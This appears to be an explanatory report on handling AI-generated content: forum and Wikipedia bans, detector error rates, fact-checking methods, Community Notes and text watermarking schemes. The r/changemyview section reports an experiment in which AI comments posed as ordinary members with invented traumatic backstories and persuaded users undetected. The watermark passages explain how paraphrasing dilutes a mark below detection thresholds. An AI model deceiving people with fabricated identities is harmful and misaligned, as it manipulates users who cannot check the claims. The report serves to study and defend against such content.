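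Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers much earlier, on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. Its moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but looked good and took almost no effort to produce, so people were posting them faster than volunteers could check them. The same imbalance later led Wikipedia to a ban, although programmers can at least test an answer by running its code.

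Enforcing the ban caused a dispute. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop suspending people based on AI detectors and hunches, because it believed they were punishing too many innocent users. Many moderators went on strike in June, and the two sides settled in August after negotiating what would count as evidence. The ban then became standing policy, covering even answers that a person wrote and an AI reworded. But it didn't stop people from taking their questions elsewhere. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study which found that the launch of ChatGPT reduced visits and new questions on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Similar Reddit communities didn't decline, perhaps because people also go there to socialize.

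### What the members of r/changemyview noticed

A disclosure rule works only if people obey it or others notice when they don't. University of Zurich researchers tested this, more or less by accident, on r/changemyview, a subreddit with several million members that forbids undisclosed AI comments. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to anyone who persuades them.

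Between November 2024 and March 2025 the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members, to test how persuasive the comments were. In some, the model invented a personal history, such as being a survivor of sexual assault or a trauma counsellor. For others, a second model had guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. The team told the moderators only after collecting the data, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

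According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and no user raised the concern that AI might have written them. The experiment caused an outcry when it became public, much of it about the invented identities and the lack of consent. The team decided not to publish, so the results have not been peer-reviewed.

The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can go unchallenged for months in a busy forum, but weaker evidence that nobody suspected anything. The forum's rules tell members not to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith and to report such problems to the moderators, so a suspicious member had reason to keep quiet in public. Comments on r/changemyview are also short, and people judge them by whether the argument is good. The false life stories probably mattered more than the prose. Someone who claims to be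 a trauma counsellor is using their own experience as the source, and other members can't check it. A sourcing rule like Wikipedia's would have excluded those claims whoever made them, but also the honest personal testimony that many people visit the forum to read.

### How often detectors and readers are wrong

Detectors have improved a great deal on average, but products still differ widely. Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, compared several detectors, allowing each to wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of human texts. Only Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education uses, met this limit without losing accuracy. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) still recommends treating any detector's result as a reference rather than as decisive, because the result holds only under particular conditions. Paraphrasing, unusual formatting or the use of a model the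 detector wasn't trained on can affect it.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites a 2025 preprint in which people who used language models heavily could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time, while people who seldom used them did only slightly better than chance. A majority vote of five experienced readers was right about 299 of 300 articles, so agreement between several experienced readers is much stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

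The advice page is too optimistic in concluding that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably made one mistake, because the number of mistakes also depends on how much AI text there is. If 200 of 1,000 new pages are AI-generated, in line with the estimate for late 2025, a reader who is right 90% of the time about both kinds will correctly tag 180 AI pages but also tag 80 of the 800 human ones. Nearly a third of the tags are then wrong. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human pages would flag only 4 of the 800.

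At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who writes 200 substantial passages a year without AI can expect about one false flag. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one. They probably aren't, because a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly while most people never are, and a series of flags looks like a pattern of misconduct.

### Enforcement, fairness and honesty

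A ban on AI-generated text is worth having even if people can easily break it. Most contributors to Wikipedia aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a clear rule tells those who didn't know what is allowed. It also saves time in the easy cases. According to the information page, editors often can't be sure where a text came from, but there are many cases where they can, such as when someone who has created many articles says, when asked, that they are AI-generated. Critics can reasonably object that the ban only catches careless contributors, since someone who rewrites a chatbot's draft and removes the telltale phrases will usually escape. Watermarks might help, but only where the company behind the chatbot has added them.

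The ban works less well against people promoting a product or a political cause, because they have a motive to hide their methods. Wiki Education reports that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly. Editors facing a determined manipulator are better off checking whether the sources support the text, since making the prose sound more human doesn't improve that support.

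The complaint about unfairness has more evidence behind it. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran 91 essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely misclassified essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of that time relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and constructions. The best current detectors are far more accurate overall, but an overall error rate of 0.5% could still hide a much higher rate for a small group. Any community that adopts a detector should test it on second-language writing from before ChatGPT.

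Non-native writers also lose more from the ban itself, because they have more use for the help. One r/AskHistorians moderator, discussing more acceptable uses of AI, gave the example of an expert on German history whose English isn't very good. Refusing that person's answer because a chatbot improved the grammar would not prevent misinformation. Wikipedia's exceptions meet some of this need by letting editors use a model to correct their spelling and grammar or to express their own ideas in a discussion, though the information page recommends a grammar checker or a translation program instead. Translation programs also make errors, but they are less likely to add facts. An expert who needs whole paragraphs rephrased still has to find another editor willing to help.

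In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years' standing says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own work. They complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, so far without success. This is only the editor's account, but the length of the dispute shows how hard it is to prove that you wrote something yourself. People can also be wrongly accused over AI text that someone else added. Whitney Lew James, an instructor on Wiki Education's panel, found that some of the flags on students' work came from AI text that was already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing.

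Appeals and the requirement for evidence beyond style help protect innocent writers. But few people can prove that they didn't use a chatbot, so the best protection is to ask them to show the passage they relied on, which anyone who read the source can do.

Disclosure is the hardest problem because Wikipedia's rules give editors a reason to hide their use of AI. The information page tells them to mention any use of a language model in the edit summary. It also allows others to reject text without examining it when they are certain a model wrote it, and an admission is about the strongest evidence they can have. If two contributors paste in the same paragraph and only one admits using a model, that contributor's text is removed at once, while the other's may stay for years. Over time this encourages concealment and makes the disclosed share of AI text a poor guide to the actual share.

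Defenders of the ban can reply that the contributor shouldn't have pasted the paragraph, and that someone who admits a mistake will probably get a warning, while someone who persistently hides it gets a block. Disclosing permitted uses, such as copyediting and translation, carries no automatic penalty but may carry a social one. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which people trusted others less, and regarded them more negatively, when they believed that AI had helped with the writing. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, instead warned on Wiki Education's panel that without proper disclosure "we could enter this culture of much greater distrust". He has a commercial interest in people worrying about undisclosed AI, but both effects could be real. Each contributor may therefore benefit from hiding their AI use, even though everyone would be better off if nobody hid it.

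A community can reduce this incentive by letting contributors keep AI-assisted text if they disclose it and quote the source passage behind each claim, as Wiki Education does with flagged text. It could automatically remove only undisclosed AI-assisted text. Reviewers would have more to read than under a ban, but they wouldn't have to guess whether AI wrote a sentence.

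## Fact-checkers and Community Notes: tracing an item and showing the evidence

Wikipedia's editors can remove a sentence that has no source, but people can post a picture on social media without citing anything. Item B is a genuine photograph with a false caption, and Item C is an anonymous fake picture with no source. In both cases, a fact-checker has to find out where the picture came from and publish enough evidence for readers to check the answer.

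### How to trace a picture or video

Fact-checkers generally work through six steps:

1. **Find the earliest copy.** A reverse image search starts from a picture instead of words and looks for matching pictures online. For a video, the fact-checker searches for several still frames. An older copy may still have its original caption, and its date rules out any later event.
2. **Identify the uploader.** The first account to post an item may have labelled it as AI or satire, or may post similar AI clips every day.
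3. **Match the place and time.** Buildings, road signs and hills should match maps and satellite images of the claimed location. The weather and shadows should fit the claimed date.
4. **Contact the source.** Whoever filmed an event can often send the original file or other shots from the same minute. The police or the people shown may be able to confirm whether it happened.
5. **Archive the evidence.** The fact-checker saves a dated copy of the post and of each page that the conclusion depends on. In practice this often comes first.
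6. **Publish the chain.** The article links to the earlier copies, maps and statements, so that readers can repeat the search and disagree with the result.

In October 2026, people were sharing a video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses. *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that the clip had been circulating since 2025 and that its maker had used AI. The older copies ruled out an explosion in October 2026, but Ukraine was also at war in 2025, so only the AI origin ruled out an earlier one. Without it, a fact-checker would have had to rely on steps 3 and 4. An explosion that size should have left other recordings, witnesses and damage visible from space, but establishing that none of these exist takes longer than finding an old upload.

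When a genuine recording has a false caption, where it was filmed can matter more than when. In June 2026 people shared videos of crowds, claiming they showed protests in Albania against a property project of Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the fact-checking network of the European Digital Media Observatory, lists these among the false stories that were particularly widespread in Europe. Faktograf, a Croatian member of the network, identified the crowds as sports fans in Poland and Spain. The videos were real, so neither an AI detector nor a record from the camera would have shown that the caption was false. Whoever filmed the fans had probably described them honestly, so the useful thing to ask that person was where they had filmed. Readers can repeat this kind of check by comparing the buildings in a video with street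 photographs of the same place.

Checking the location can also expose a fake picture when there is no older copy to find. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) reproduces a note from the social network X about an AI-generated image of a building. The note's writer compared the image with satellite pictures of the place where the building supposedly stood, and they didn't match.

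Some fakes give fact-checkers much less to trace. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) concerns a clip of a woman who appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. The clip only shows someone giving an opinion, so there is no event for witnesses to confirm or deny, and fact-checkers can't contact the woman because she doesn't exist. With videos like this, they depend more on finding the uploader or on technical signs of AI generation.

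### *Holding the Line* and the limits of technical tools

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides a fact-checker's job into three parts. *Authentication* means confirming that an item is what it is presented as, for example a photograph and not a generated image. *Verification* means confirming the facts the item supposedly shows. *Transparency* means letting the audience see how the journalists reached their conclusion. Authentication roughly corresponds to the questions of origin and fixity, and verification roughly corresponds to those of support and truth.

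Their example is a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Even if investigators prove that the photograph is real, they still don't know whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile or fell there on the day in question. New York Times journalists consulted experts to establish where the fragment came from.

The Princeton report grew out of a one-day workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists in June 2026, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often each difficulty arises. The main problem it describes is that faking is easy, checking is slow, and dismissing a true report as fake takes almost no effort. Checking may also get slower, because AI can now fabricate many of the things reporters check against, including websites, documents and voices on the phone. Participants pointed out that a journalist often has no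 reliable way to confirm that the person on a video call is human, which is a problem for step 4.

Schellmann and colleagues recommend that newsrooms pool their verification work, as news agencies once pooled reporting, and that specialist teams publish their methods step by step. This seems sensible, since a small newsroom can't afford its own investigations team but can follow the steps another team has published.

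#### Content Credentials in a newsroom

The report also describes how one unnamed news organisation tried to use C2PA, the standard for signed records of how a file was made and edited. The software that imported its photographs stripped out the records, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix this. It then wrongly feared that its new archiving system was doing the same. By July 2026 the records survived inside the organisation, but its publishing software still didn't support them, so the photographs lost their records just before publication and only staff could inspect their history.

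Publishing the full record could also reveal an anonymous source's location or help an authoritarian government track a reporter. Some organisations deliberately give photographers in dangerous places cameras without C2PA, and many freelancers don't have it either, so honest newsrooms will keep publishing important photographs without credentials.

Credentials help even less with viral posts. Newsrooms often get pictures of breaking news from social media, and Schellmann and colleagues note that the platforms regularly strip metadata from uploads. A fact-checker may recover the metadata by getting the original file from the uploader, but has to find the uploader first.

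#### Detectors and watermarks

If fact-checkers suspect that a particular company's generator made a picture, they can run it through that company's watermark detector. A positive result is strong evidence of AI, but a negative one doesn't rule out other companies' generators. General AI detectors cover more generators but give less certain answers. Reporters at the workshop complained that they couldn't do much with a 70% confidence rating that an image wasn't AI-generated, or explain it to readers. They understandably wanted a yes or no, but a tool that reported every 70% as a "yes" would only make its mistakes harder to see.

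Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half real but miscaptioned. The best system was right 70% of the time. The systems also missed more fakes as image generators improved. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. None of the systems was trained further for the test, and newer detectors would probably do better. But a detector that works well today may still fail on next year's images, while better generators don't make an older copy of a picture any weaker as evidence.

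Nobody seems to have counted how often watermarks or credentials settle a case. EDMO's monthly totals include the number of fact-checks that involved AI, but not the evidence used to prove it. The notes that users attach to posts on X give a rough hint. Among notes on AI-generated content up to January 2026, only about 9% of those on images and 12% of those on videos named a specific AI system. Somebody relying on a company's watermark would usually name its product, and many of the notes that did name a system were linking to a chatbot's opinion. So watermarks or credentials probably settled only a small minority of these cases, although their use may have grown since.

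### How much checked misinformation is AI-generated?

EDMO publishes the most regular figures. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network surveys its members each month about the disinformation they detected the month before. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) reports that 35 organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,525 fact-checks in September 2026. Of these, 235 (15%) concerned material created or manipulated with AI. Examples included videos of Ukrainians being forced into the army and a picture of the Italian prime minister wearing a Palestinian flag at the United Nations.

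The figures for earlier months come from NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) for October 2025, EDMO (2025) for November, EDMO (2026) for December and Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) for July 2026. The June figure is from the report that listed the Albanian videos.

| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
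| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share rose quickly in late 2025 but has gone up and down since. It was about 11% in May 2026, rose in June and fell again in August. Some of this variation depends on the news. EDMO attributes June's rise partly to a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans during the World Cup.

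The British charity Full Fact gives a higher figure in *What's the harm?* (2026), where AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Full Fact suspected AI in four of its checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025).

All these figures describe what fact-checkers chose to check, which isn't a random sample of misinformation. Fact-checkers may pick AI videos because they are popular or easy to explain. A viral fake may also be counted five times if five members of a network check it. Agência Brasil (2026) reports a study of 1,294 fact-checks by the Brazilian organisation Lupa, in which 81.2% of the AI cases dated from between January 2024 and March 2026. That percentage is a share of the AI cases alone, so it doesn't measure how much misinformation involves AI.

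Real media with false descriptions remain more common than AI fakes, so even a perfect AI detector would miss most visual misinformation. Chrysidis and colleagues used software to sort about 150,000 posts on X that had notes about misleading images or videos. Of the images, 60% were genuine but miscaptioned, 23% edited and 16% AI-generated. Of the videos, 76% were miscaptioned and 13% AI-generated. The software agreed with human labels on about nine in ten of the 600 posts that the team checked. The data go back to 2021, so the AI share in late 2025 was higher than these averages. Full Fact also warns in its annual report for 2026 that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

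AI fakes also vary in how serious they are. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. It judged 94 of them substantively misleading, but found that only 46 had substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The sample wasn't representative, but the findings suggest that fact-checkers could save a lot of time by first asking what would happen if people believed a fake.

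### How Community Notes works

Professional fact-checkers can't trace everything. Community Notes, which began as a pilot on Twitter (now X) in January 2021, lets users do some of the work. A contributor writes a short note on a misleading post and cites a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The note appears under the post for everyone on X once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

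The software that applies this agreement rule doesn't ask people about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated earlier notes. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that best fit this equation across all ratings:

*rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)*

The last term accounts for people approving of notes that favour their own side. A note's helpfulness is the approval that remains after removing that effect, and X shows the note only if its helpfulness passes a threshold. According to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the inferred viewpoints in practice line up closely with the political left and right.

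Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 the other. All 90 find note P helpful, but none of the 10 do. Note Q is rated helpful by 70% of each group. A simple vote would favour P by 90% to 70%. If we set the two viewpoints at −1 and +1 and ignore the average rating and raters' leniency, P has a helpfulness of 0.5 with a strong slant, while Q has 0.7 with no slant. The agreement rule therefore favours Q. The software also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

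Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree makes it harder for one political side to push through its own notes, but it doesn't guarantee that a note is true. Two groups that disagree about politics can share the same misconception, and an accurate note about a bitterly divisive subject may never get enough agreement. Schellmann and colleagues also warn that trolls can use the system to make misleading claims look verified.

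### Accuracy, sources and the notes nobody sees

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2024 study in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). Medicine has unusually good public sources, so notes on a disputed war video may be less accurate. The study also predates AI-written notes.

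The evidence on how citations affect ratings is weaker. Li and Bakker compared notes written by their own AI program with notes written by people on the same posts. Raters preferred the AI notes, and the reasons they selected suggested that those notes had better sources and more neutral language. Because the notes differed in both ways, the study can't show how much the sources alone contributed. Another study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that people trusted fact-checks more when a note explained what was wrong with the post than when they saw a generic misinformation flag. This supports showing the evidence as well as the verdict.

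Most proposed notes never reach ordinary users; Chrysidis and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 11.5% are ever shown. One reason is a shortage of raters, since 54% of the notes without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. Another is disagreement. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or already had a verdict, Miller and colleagues found that raters had judged 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, leaving about four in five undecided. Some of the undecided notes were probably poor or unnecessary, so a hidden note isn't always a failure of the system. But a correct trace of a viral post can also stay hidden from most users.

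### Community Notes on synthetic media

Contributors are slower to write notes on AI-generated pictures, but raters seem more likely to agree about them. The data from Chrysidis and colleagues run to January 2026:

| Type of post | Median time to first note | Posts where raters agreed on at least one note |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned image | 9.4 hours | 28% |
| Edited image | 8.5 hours | 30% |
| AI-generated image | 11.7 hours | 31% |
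| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 hours | 30% |
| Edited video | 9.8 hours | 30% |
| AI-generated video | 11.3 hours | 36% |

The last column includes posts where raters agreed that a note was unhelpful, so fewer posts than it shows had a note the public could see. The times run only until the first note was proposed, and that note then needs ratings.

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more about AI videos because many still have visible faults and because detection tools give raters a common reference. Raters may also agree more because whether a video is AI-generated is a narrower and less political question than whether a caption is fair. However, the study probably overstates how well the system handles AI videos. It includes only posts with notes, and the researchers relied partly on those notes to identify the AI content. If nobody recognised a fake, it isn't in the data,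 and if contributors mistook it for real footage from another event, the researchers may have counted it as miscaptioned. As generators improve, a smaller share of fakes will be easy to recognise.

AI-generated images were also unusually popular on X, where their share of the most popular 1% of noted image posts was on average 1.56 times their share of all noted image posts. People tended to like them rather than reply or repost. Fewer replies may mean that fewer people point out that something is wrong, which could partly explain why notes on these images were slower.

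Contributors increasingly cite chatbots as evidence. Of the notes on images that named an AI system, 47% named Grok, the chatbot on X, and many notes linked directly to one of its replies. In the test of detection systems, Grok 4.1 Fast caught only 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones. That model is now old, but when Full Fact (2026) asked several newer chatbots about fakes and false claims in August, more than one gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published its own check. A link to a chatbot's reply may satisfy the requirement to cite a source, but it doesn't lead back to an original picture, place or witness, so a reader can't repeat the check.

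### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. People's ratings still determine which notes are shown, and X labels the AI notes for raters. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% by September 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product, although the scoring software and the data are public.

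Most of the AI notes come from SpaceXAI's program, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but received only 22% of the ratings. It saves raters' time by choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed and deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. People and AI mostly covered different posts. Of the posts that showed a note, 42% had no human-written note and 30% had no AI-written one.

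A new AI writer first has to pass a test on 50 notes, at least 95% of which must contain working links. This is a very weak check, because Wikipedia's editors keep finding chatbot text with working links to pages that don't contain the claim. The Community Writer has a better check for posts with pictures or video, in which another model looks at screenshots of the post and of the cited pages. If the note claims that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture in its original setting. This automates part of step 1. *XNote* (2026) builds test material for the same task from misleading image posts, the notes on them and related pages found by searching for the image.

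Because the Community Writer is trained on ratings, it learns which notes people find helpful, which isn't quite the same as which notes are true. As long as raters open the sources, the notes they find helpful should mostly be true. If they begin to trust confidently worded notes with respectable links without checking them, the program will learn to produce such notes. Nobody has published a count of how often the sources in AI-written notes support them.

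Li and Bakker provide the best outside evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their program published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using more than 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Calling the AI notes better liked across the political spectrum therefore slightly overstates the result, though neither side clearly liked them less.

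X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes. One likely reason is that the AI notes often came later. The program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first and had longer to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but they had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The program could search the web for a medical claim and find an authoritative page, but often no such page exists for a new fake picture.

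People and AI can also work on the same note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a process in which an experienced contributor flags a post, a model drafts a note, and raters suggest changes that the model can use to revise it. This probably makes better use of both than asking people only to vote, since a rater who recognises the street in a video can supply the missing evidence.

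### Is tracing too slow?

Critics object that a fake will have done its damage before anyone finishes tracing it, and there is evidence for this. Although people in the pilot who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post, a study of the full rollout found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute this to notes arriving too late in a post's life.

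Other studies found large effects. Miller and colleagues cite one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another which found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete them. These results don't have to contradict the rollout study. A note can work well on everyone who sees it and still make little difference overall, because it can't affect reposts that have already happened. If a note cuts later reposts by 46%, its total effect depends on when it arrives:

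| Share of reposts before the note appears | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 2% |

These shares are illustrative, but they show why a few hours matter. A median of more than eleven hours passes before anyone even proposes a note on an AI-generated video, which is too slow for a clip that spreads in an afternoon.

AI writers could shorten the delay. X now gives the most successful ones a wide selection of posts that users have questioned, for example by asking Grok whether they are true. In June 2026, half of those posts entered the selection within about three hours of publication, and a tenth within nine minutes. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The notes still have to wait for ratings, and speed helps less with a new fake that nobody has traced yet.

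Tracing an item also helps later, because fakes come back. The mushroom cloud had been circulating since 2025, and the picture of a man falling from a roller coaster came from a year-old reel. Once a fact-checker has traced the original and published the chain, they or anyone else who finds it can refute the next version in minutes. Community Notes contributors evidently use this work. According to research that Miller and colleagues cite, notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. Another study found that community notes are faster than professional fact-checks but tend to build on them when the misinformation is common.

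Volunteers and AI programs can pass on an existing trace quickly, but somebody still has to find the uploader, phone the witness and identify the town in the video. Platforms that treat notes as a cheap replacement for fact-checkers may therefore weaken the notes as well. In the United States, Meta has introduced Community Notes and ended its third-party fact-checking programme.

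## Watermarks placed by the generator

Tracing an anonymous picture is slow partly because nothing in it identifies its maker. To prevent this problem, a generator can hide a signal, called a watermark, in the text or pictures it produces. The watermark can remain when people copy them to another site.

### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known text watermark in 2023. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, summarise how the Maryland scheme changes that draw:

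1. Software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random. A fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on a green list and the rest on a red list. The split depends on the previous token, so no word is always green.
2. The software raises the model's score for each green token by a fixed amount, δ (delta), and the model draws as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

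The boost has the most effect where several tokens are plausible. With δ = 2, a common test setting, the odds of a green token rise about 7.4 times. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, it rises to 71%. But if a single red token had a probability of 99%, the green share rises only from 1% to 7%, so the model will still usually write the red token.

Someone writing without the key uses green tokens only by luck, so about a fraction γ of their tokens will be green. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that:

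*z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which is the typical size of chance variation.

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is about 6.5, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a billion times. If heavy rewriting then leaves only 65 green tokens, z drops to about 2.4, which unmarked text reaches about once in a hundred times. A detector set to allow 1% false alarms might flag the rewritten passage, but a stricter one wouldn't. These odds assume that each token is a separate draw, which may not hold for text that repeats the same phrases.

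The mark is easier to detect in longer passages, because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the first case, z is 3.3 for 50 tokens and 13 for 800. The rewritten passage had 32.5% green tokens, which would give a z of 4.9 at 800 tokens. So a long article may still be recognisable after a rewrite that would hide the mark in a paragraph. This fits follow-up work by Kirchenbauer's group, described by Adobe Experience League, in which paraphrasing diluted the mark but didn't always erase it.

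Researchers still use the scheme for testing. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), for example, uses it with the same γ of 0.25. But the boost makes the model favour some words over others, which the watermarks now in commercial products avoid.

### How SynthID and textGrain work

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a watermark built into the model's choice of words. A model normally uses a random number to choose between two equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a key and the few preceding words determine that number instead. The choice looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.

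Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a small knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates using its ordinary probabilities, and the same token can come up more than once. The key determines each candidate's score, and the higher score wins each match. Suppose there is one match and the scores can only be 0 or 1. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner has a score of 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a token in unmarked text. If both candidates are the same token, the match changes nothing. The detector averages the scores over the whole passage and checks whether the result is higher than expected for unmarked text, much as the green-list detector does.

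Watermarking needn't make a model prefer particular words. In an interview in 樊晓丽 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, textGrain's lead author, Li Xiang, describes a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Any one key changes the odds, but averaged over all keys they stay at 50%. Anthropic reports that Google tested the effect on quality by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users, and found no significant difference in how often people gave a thumbs up or down.

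SynthID for images works quite differently from the text version. One neural network makes slight changes to the pixels, and another, trained alongside it, detects the pattern. SynthID can therefore mark a finished picture, whereas a text watermark of this kind has to be added while the model is choosing words. A picture also has far more room for a signal. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million places for a change too small to see, while a 200-token paragraph has at most 200 choices, and grammar or facts dictate many of them.

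In some earlier text watermarks, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, is designed to preserve more variety by limiting how much of the model's randomness the watermark can use up.

This makes the basic version of textGrain harder to detect after heavy editing, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) prove in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. For a 10,000-token text in which the model was about 90% sure of each token, their formulas suggest, ignoring constant factors, that a detector needs about 10% of the tokens to have kept the textGrain mark, but only about 3% for an older scheme called Gumbel-max. The proof concerns the limit of very long texts, so these percentages are only illustrative. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat other methods, including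 SynthID, in its own tests, but gave no figures for the comparison. The proof and OpenAI's claim could both be correct, since a scheme may do well on ordinary passages and still fail sooner when very little of the mark is left.

### What a detection shows, and what silence shows

Detecting a watermark shows that a particular generator probably produced or processed at least some of the content. Anthropic says detection can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Claude's translation of an article written by a person carries the full mark, because Claude chose every word.

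Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that using Claude only to proofread could trigger a detection. Two days later Anthropic explained that a few corrections might not be enough to register. A light edit will usually leave too little of the mark to detect, but an edit that rephrases every other sentence may leave enough.

The strength of the watermark signal doesn't measure how much of a text AI wrote. According to 樊晓丽, OpenAI also warns that its watermark can't establish who owns a text, who is legally responsible for it, which account produced it, or whether it is true.

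Detecting a watermark is therefore not a good way to tell whether an editor has broken Wikipedia's rules about AI. The rules allow an editor to translate an article from the French Wikipedia with Claude if they check the result, but the whole text has a watermark. An editor who gets a chatbot to write an article and then rewords it has broken the rules, and may leave no detectable watermark.

When the detector finds no watermark, a person may have written the text. But the text may also have come from another company's model or an older version of the same model, or be too short or too heavily reworded for the watermark to be detected. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a sensible approach for images. If the company's verification tool finds no signal, it doesn't give a definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the image.

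### Who marks what, and who can check

By early December 2026, three of the largest AI companies were marking their output in these ways:

| Company | Text | Pictures and sound | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | The public, for images, through a growing set of Google products |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Signed metadata on files, but no watermark | Eligible organisations for text; anyone for files |
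| OpenAI | textGrain, by default only in the EU | SynthID and signed metadata on images; SynthID on audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations for text; anyone for images and audio |

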